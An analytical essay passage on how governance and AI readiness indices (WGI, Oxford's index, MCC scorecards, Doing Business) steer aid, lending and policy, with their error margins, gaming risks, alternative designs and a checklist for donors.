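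A government can adopt an index rank as a target. Levy Yeyati quotes two such targets from the Saudi data and AI strategy, a place among the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and one in the top ten of an open data index. The AI target, as quoted, doesn't name an index, and Saudi Arabia has placed in the top 15 of several. It came 14th in the 2025 Global AI Index, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia declares 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence*. It was also 15th in Oxford's corrected table and, as Communicate's *Saudi Arabia ranks 15th globally for AI research papers* (2025) reported, 15th in another index for its number of AI publications. These three rankings measure different things. The Oxford rank has an interval from 5th to 27th, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has reached the top 15 even on that index.

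A country can also meet a rank target because another country's score fell, or miss it despite improving because others improved more. A target for a single measure avoids both problems. For example, if a government promises to publish a register of the algorithms it uses, which only 6 of 36 OECD governments have done, it controls whether it keeps the promise, and citizens can check.

### Scores that steer aid

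The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that makes large grants called compacts, uses a governance score to help decide which countries get money. According to the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards*, President George W. Bush announced the idea for the agency in 2002 as a partnership with relatively well-governed countries, identified by objective criteria.

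MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes the current scorecard, which rates each candidate country on 22 indicators from outside sources. A country passes the scorecard if it passes at least 11 of them, including Personal Freedom and either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability. For most indicators, passing means scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes.

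Both compulsory parts use the WGI. According to its indicator guide, MCC (2025) takes Control of Corruption directly from the World Bank and converts the Bank's voice and accountability score into Personal Freedom:

Personal Freedom = 16.16 × voice and accountability + 37.24

The pass mark is 25, which corresponds to −0.76 on the World Bank's scale of roughly −2.5 to 2.5. The typical WGI margin of ±0.31 becomes ±5 points after conversion, so a country that scores between 20 and 30 could truly be on either side of the pass mark. Control of Corruption has the same problem at the median, where a country that scores 0.1 above it still has about a 30 percent chance of a true score below it, even if the median itself is exact.

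Comparing countries with a median also makes results less stable, since a country can fail because its peers improved. A country can also move into a different peer group. MCC compares countries within income groups to offset the advantage of wealth, and the poorest group includes countries with income of up to $2,155 per person. A country that grows just past that limit is compared with a different median and faces a harder schooling test, based on girls' completion of lower secondary school instead of primary school.

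In November 2026, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported that Liberia had passed 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than the minimum. If two of those passes were mistaken and none of the failures were, Liberia should not have passed the scorecard.

MCC's board reduces this risk by using judgement. It treats the scorecard as a key factor, looks at why a country passed only one of the two corruption and accountability indicators, and consults embassies and outside experts. But under the rules the board will not consider a country below the Personal Freedom bar, so a country that narrowly misses it does not get this closer look.

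The rules also change. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* reported in November 2025 that the new scorecards loosened key criteria, notably on corruption. Under the current rules, a country can fail Control of Corruption and still pass by way of Government Accountability. A country may therefore have moved from fail to pass that year without any change in its governance.

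The evidence supports using the WGI as a rough first screen, followed by a close look at countries, preferably on both sides of the cutoff. An AI readiness index would have trouble qualifying even as a first screen under MCC's own standards. MCC looks for indicators that are public, cover most candidates, are comparable across countries, have a clear link to economic growth, measure things governments can influence, and give consistent results from year to year. The Oxford index is public and covers nearly every country. But nobody has established that its scores are comparable enough to rank countries, its links to outcomes come mostly from broad differences between countries, and it went from three pillars to six between consecutive editions.

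### Scores that steer lending

Some credit rating agencies, which influence what governments pay to borrow, rely on the WGI. According to Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Serbia at 'BB+'; Outlook Positive* (2026), Fitch's model uses 18 variables, and the WGI have the highest weight. Serbia stood at the 44th percentile, and Fitch counts any percentile below 50 against a country. The typical margin of error on a single WGI score at that percentile runs from about the 32nd to the 56th, so the data do not clearly place Serbia in the lower half. Averaging several WGI scores would narrow the range somewhat if their errors are independent.

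The other agencies use the indicators to different degrees. Kelly, who is proposing a rival index, writes in *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments* that all three major agencies rely heavily on the WGI. The paper's details support this for Moody's, which uses the WGI as its main source for scoring institutions. For S&P, Kelly finds no prescribed indicator, only a statement that its analysis may draw on bodies such as the World Bank.

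The World Bank's *Usage Advisory* states that the Worldwide Governance Indicators are for research and policy analysis and "not intended to serve as definitive criteria" for credit ratings or other critical financial decisions. The advisory followed the World Bank's *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), which noted that some agencies use ranks and that these may be less relevant to creditworthiness than absolute measures. A government's rank can fall when other countries improve, even if its ability to repay has not changed. The World Bank has published scores on a fixed scale since December 2025, but Fitch was still using percentiles in July 2026.

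Unlike a ranking, a rating agency's model can work with WGI scores that are biased between regions, as long as the scores help to predict default, though borrowers in underrated regions would pay more to borrow. *The Use of Corruption Indicators in Sovereign Ratings*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a strong correlation between the three agencies' ratings and common corruption indicators. That correlation cannot establish predictive value, because agencies that use governance scores as inputs will produce ratings that correlate with them. NatureFinance's *Getting institutional assessments right* objects that agencies often use indicators that were not designed to predict default, but an indicator designed for one purpose can serve another. The relevant test is whether governments with similar debts and incomes but worse scores default more often.

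Funding is much less closely tied to AI indices. Levy Yeyati writes that billions in budgets depend on their scores, but names no grant or loan that depended on one. The closest example is the United Arab Emirates, which Levy Yeyati says set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings.

### Peers, single indicators, time and research

An index is more useful to readers who want to compare a country with its peers and don't need a world ranking. MCC's income groups can supply the peers. Egypt, the Philippines and Viet Nam are all in the middle group, and their corrected Oxford scores are 59.1, 60.5 and 60.0. Two countries chosen in advance need to be about 2.6 points apart to differ clearly, so Egypt's ministry can say that the country is level with the other two on this index, but not that it is behind them. A claim that two countries are level depends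 less on the raters than a claim about first place, as long as the index doesn't score one of them more harshly.

Checking single indicators depends least on whether scores are comparable across countries. If the dataset records no method for assessing AI risks in a country, an official there can quickly find out whether one exists. If it does, the official can send the document to the publisher. If it doesn't, the ministry has found a gap without needing to compare countries. The World Bank likewise directs WGI users to the individual indicators beneath the six composites. However, a country may not need everything that its indicators show is missing. Switzerland's low Policy Capacity score, for example, may mostly reflect a choice to govern AI sector by sector.

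Scores can track a country over time only if the publisher keeps its method the same or recalculates old scores. Even then, random error affects changes much more than levels. The formula for the gap between two WGI dimensions also applies to the change in one score between two years. If the score has a reliability of 0.95 in each year and the two years correlate at 0.93, the change has a reliability of only 0.29. The estimated effect in a regression on changes would then be less than a third of the true effect on average. This is one more reason why most of the tests that followed countries over time found no clear link between rising readiness scores and better government. Those tests give little support for telling a minister that ten more points will improve public services.

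Researchers can more safely use a readiness score to describe broad differences between countries or as a control variable. To learn whether AI rules affect investment, they should instead use dated laws and enforcement records. Before relating one index to another, they should remove the components that both contain.

### Investing for the index

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", spending effort on what the publishers count instead of what their citizens need. The weights in the 2025 Oxford index make this plausible. Policy Capacity, which credits national AI policies, the resources behind them and international cooperation, has a weight of 10 percent. Suppose a country scores 56.7 in total, as Kazakhstan did in 58th place, but only 40 on this pillar. Raising the pillar to 100, the score Egypt and Serbia already have, would add 6 points to the total and move the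 country past Serbia, in 40th place. To gain as much from AI Infrastructure, which has a weight of 25 percent, it would have to raise that pillar by 24 points, and data centres cost much more than a strategy with a budget line and a few signed agreements.

Governments can score very well on such items. Sustainability ME News reported that Saudi Arabia came first for government strategy on the Global AI Index, then published by the British outlet Tortoise Media, with a perfect score on every criterion. The criteria included having a national strategy and a dedicated AI agency. A publisher can limit the reward for such scores by giving the item a low weight. Government strategy counted for only 4 percent of Tortoise's 2023 total.

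The evidence that governments actually behave this way is thin. Levy Yeyati's summary calls the perverse incentives "real", but the paper's examples are mixed:

- Levy Yeyati reports the barely funded Latin American strategies in a footnote, as anecdotal evidence.
- The Saudi target is a documented intention to climb, but not evidence that officials neglected anything else to do so.
- Levy Yeyati suggests that good scores on the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before either index existed, so those scores cannot have prompted it.
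- The American example is that a high rank on Tortoise's index reinforces a policy of favouring venture capital. The United States had that policy, and a large venture capital industry, decades before the index.

In the March 2026 version, Levy Yeyati writes more cautiously that flaws in the indices "might" create this incentive. That wording fits the evidence better.

The gap between published frameworks and frameworks in operation, which is wider in the Global South than in the North, also doesn't show whether governments write documents to satisfy index publishers. Governments with new policies and too few staff would produce such a gap too. A better test would compare each government's behaviour on items that an index counts with its behaviour on similar uncounted items, before and after the publisher announced the list. If governments improved only on the counted items, the index would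 be the likely reason.

### What Doing Business showed

The World Bank's Doing Business index offers a longer record, because governments tried to climb it for about fifteen years. India's government aimed for the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, of the Center for Global Development, recalculated India's results and attributed the country's recent rise mostly to changes in the index's method. Egypt's rise on the Oxford index has the same weakness.

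The Bank discontinued the index in 2021 because of problems with its data. It had paused publication in August 2020 after learning of irregular changes to the data, and its review that December found problems in the figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The correction moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired, reported that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's result while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role.

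A change of seven places is smaller than the twelve-place gain Viet Nam made in January 2026, when Oxford Insights corrected its own table, so readers have little chance of spotting a manipulated score from the ranks alone. Publishing item-level data and a record of every revision would help more, because outsiders could ask why a particular entry changed.

The reforms changed the law, but not necessarily what firms experienced. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the time Doing Business recorded for procedures such as getting a construction permit with the time firms reported in the Bank's own surveys. The legal times were a poor guide to the times firms reported. In countries with weak enforcement, firms negotiated individual deals with officials, so an investor could learn little from the written rule. A government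 could shorten the legal procedure and move up the ranking without changing much for most firms. Some reforms may have worked, but the index could not distinguish them from the rest.

### The case for rankings

There is good evidence that governments respond to rankings. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments changed their business regulations after the World Bank began ranking them publicly in Doing Business, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. They also tested whether the ranks influence investors, in an experiment with American portfolio managers. In India, they describe a long effort across several ministries, which a report without ranks might never have prompted.

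*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime after they entered the US State Department's annual report, which grades governments on their efforts against trafficking. Countries on the report's watch list were also more likely to do so. The report sorts countries into tiers, so a publisher may be able to put pressure on governments without ranking them individually.

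MCC makes the same argument for its scorecard. MCC (2023) argues that governments reform to qualify before they receive any money, which it calls the "MCC Effect". Liberia has at least organised itself to qualify. Its finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on the path from scorecard to compact, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Such an office can press other ministries to send more girls to school, but it can also concentrate on the indicators closest to the pass mark, regardless of their importance.

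Critics and defenders therefore agree that governments respond to indicators, but disagree about whether the response is useful. That depends mostly on the indicator. If it measures a reform directly, a government can raise its score only by carrying out the reform. A government that publishes a working register of its algorithms to improve its score still gives citizens the register. But if the indicator measures something that usually accompanies a capable administration, such as a strategy, a government can write the strategy without becoming more capable. Publishers who want rankings to prompt useful reform should therefore prefer indicators of things that are valuable in themselves, such as completed audits and complaints resolved by regulators, even though these are harder to collect than strategies.

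### Designs that claim less

Some publishers have tried to keep the attention and drop the false precision. Each design gives up some ability to compare countries.

| Design | Example | What a reader can still compare | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | AGILE's four profiles | Countries in distant tiers | Differences within a tier, and fairness at the borders |
| Scores by topic, no total | The World Bank's Business Ready | Countries on one topic | An overall order |
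| Country assessment | UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology | Findings, in words | Any common score |
| Dashboard or repository | The OECD's policy navigator | Individual policies | Any judgement of quality or quantity |
| Modules that countries choose | Levy Yeyati's adaptive index | The shared foundation | Comparison between countries on different modules |

AGILE's 2025 edition sorts countries into tiers ranging from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers". The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* argues that such an index is valuable for exposing gaps, not for ranking. It also reports that countries with public data on AI governance score much higher on institutional maturity, and takes this as a sign that transparency drives progress. But visibility bias would produce the same result, because researchers can credit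 countries only for what they can see.

The Latin American AI Index sorts countries into three groups. eTrade for all reports that the 2025 edition classes Chile, Brazil and Uruguay as pioneers, with scores above 60, and eight countries as adopters, the middle group. The rest are explorers. Readers can trust that a pioneer is generally ahead of an explorer, but a country with 59 points may be as ready as one with 61. MCC's pass mark in effect creates two tiers, and errors near the mark affect which countries can apply for large grants. Tiers are therefore safer than ranks for describing countries, but not necessarily for deciding which ones receive grants.

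The World Bank's Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business and first appeared in 2024, scores legal rules, public services and firms' experience separately and doesn't rank countries overall. Separate scores would also suit AI governance well, since a score for practice would show where a law exists only on paper. Journalists can still average the scores, but the publisher doesn't endorse the result.

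UNESCO published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help governments carry out its recommendation on the ethics of AI. A national team works with UNESCO to assess the country through quantitative and qualitative questions on law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The team produces a report with recommendations instead of a rank. Local researchers can read local documents and explain why a rule is missing, which is not possible with a checklist compiled abroad. However, two national teams may judge similar situations differently, and nobody can put their reports on one scale. Levy Yeyati describes this as a trade-off in which an index that captures more local detail is harder to keep consistent across countries.

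Governments also take part in the assessment, so it has some of the weaknesses of a self-report. They have less reason to exaggerate when their answers don't affect their rank or funding, but a donor who tied funding to the answers would restore that incentive.

The OECD's searchable collection lists AI initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its Saudi entries include the national strategy and a drug regulator's software for summarising foreign rules. A count of entries would give these two equal weight, so the collection is useful for finding policies but not for scoring them. Publishing every item behind an index, as Oxford Insights and the World Bank do, does not make the index less comparable. Readers can then drop irrelevant items and check doubtful ones, though a ministry can also choose the weights that give it the highest score.

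Levy Yeyati proposes pairing a conventional composite with an Adaptive AI Readiness Index, which the 2026 version calls a scorecard. The composite would build six pillars from parts of existing indices and allow comparison across countries. In the adaptive part, each country would choose modules and weight them in consultation with businesses and citizens. Possible measures include how often auditors examine high-risk systems and how much AI shortens processing times for government services. Regional development institutions would give technical help but not score countries, and finance would not depend on the results.

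Levy Yeyati argues that this removes the competition, because Uruguay could close its gaps in digital government without beating Estonia. That is probably right, but a government that sets its own goals can still set easy ones to look good at home. The modules also make rankings meaningless by design. Suppose country A scores 80 on innovation and 40 on inclusion, and country B scores 40 and 80. If each gives its own strength three-quarters of the weight, both get 70, although they are 40 points apart on each subject.

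The composite would also have the faults of its sources. If two publishers both missed a Portuguese document, the composite would miss it too. Levy Yeyati outlines a twelve-month pilot in Latin America, then an expansion to 30–50 countries. A pilot could test the proposal's central promise by checking whether governments change their plans after using the index. Until then, the adaptive index is a reasonable planning tool for a government that has already decided what it wants, but it is not useful for choosing between countries.

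### A checklist for a ministry or donor

Suppose a donor wants to fund a regional training centre for AI regulators, and a memo recommends Kazakhstan because a headline called it Central Asia's leader in AI readiness. The donor can check the claim in six steps.

1. **State the comparison.** The memo needs Kazakhstan to be ahead of its neighbours now, in the ability to regulate AI. Its 16-place rise in the 2025 Oxford index is irrelevant, and the change of method would make it unreliable anyway.
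2. **Check what the score contains.** Infrastructure and the AI industry make up half of the Oxford total. Kazakhstan's new supercomputer may help there, but it doesn't train regulators. The donor should look at the Governance pillar and the items beneath it.
3. **Compare the gap with the error.** Kazakhstan is 58th and Uzbekistan 62nd, in the same statistical tier, so the total gives no good reason to prefer one to the other. Kyrgyzstan is 119th, three tiers lower, and clearly behind on this index.
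4. **Find an index with its own evidence.** The Global Index on Responsible AI, which relies on local researchers, places Kyrgyzstan second in Asia. The memo's order does not survive a change of publisher.
5. **Open the items and ask someone who reads the language.** To find out why Kyrgyzstan's two scores differ so much, the donor can compare the documents behind them and telephone the regulators to ask about staff, budgets and recent cases.
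6. **Consider what the decision rewards.** If governments learn that the donor chooses by Oxford rank, they have a reason to work on Oxford's items. If the donor asks for evidence of completed inspections, they have a reason to inspect.

After these steps, the donor can keep Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan on the list, add Kyrgyzstan because the two indices differ sharply on it, and choose among the three based on what their regulators have actually done.
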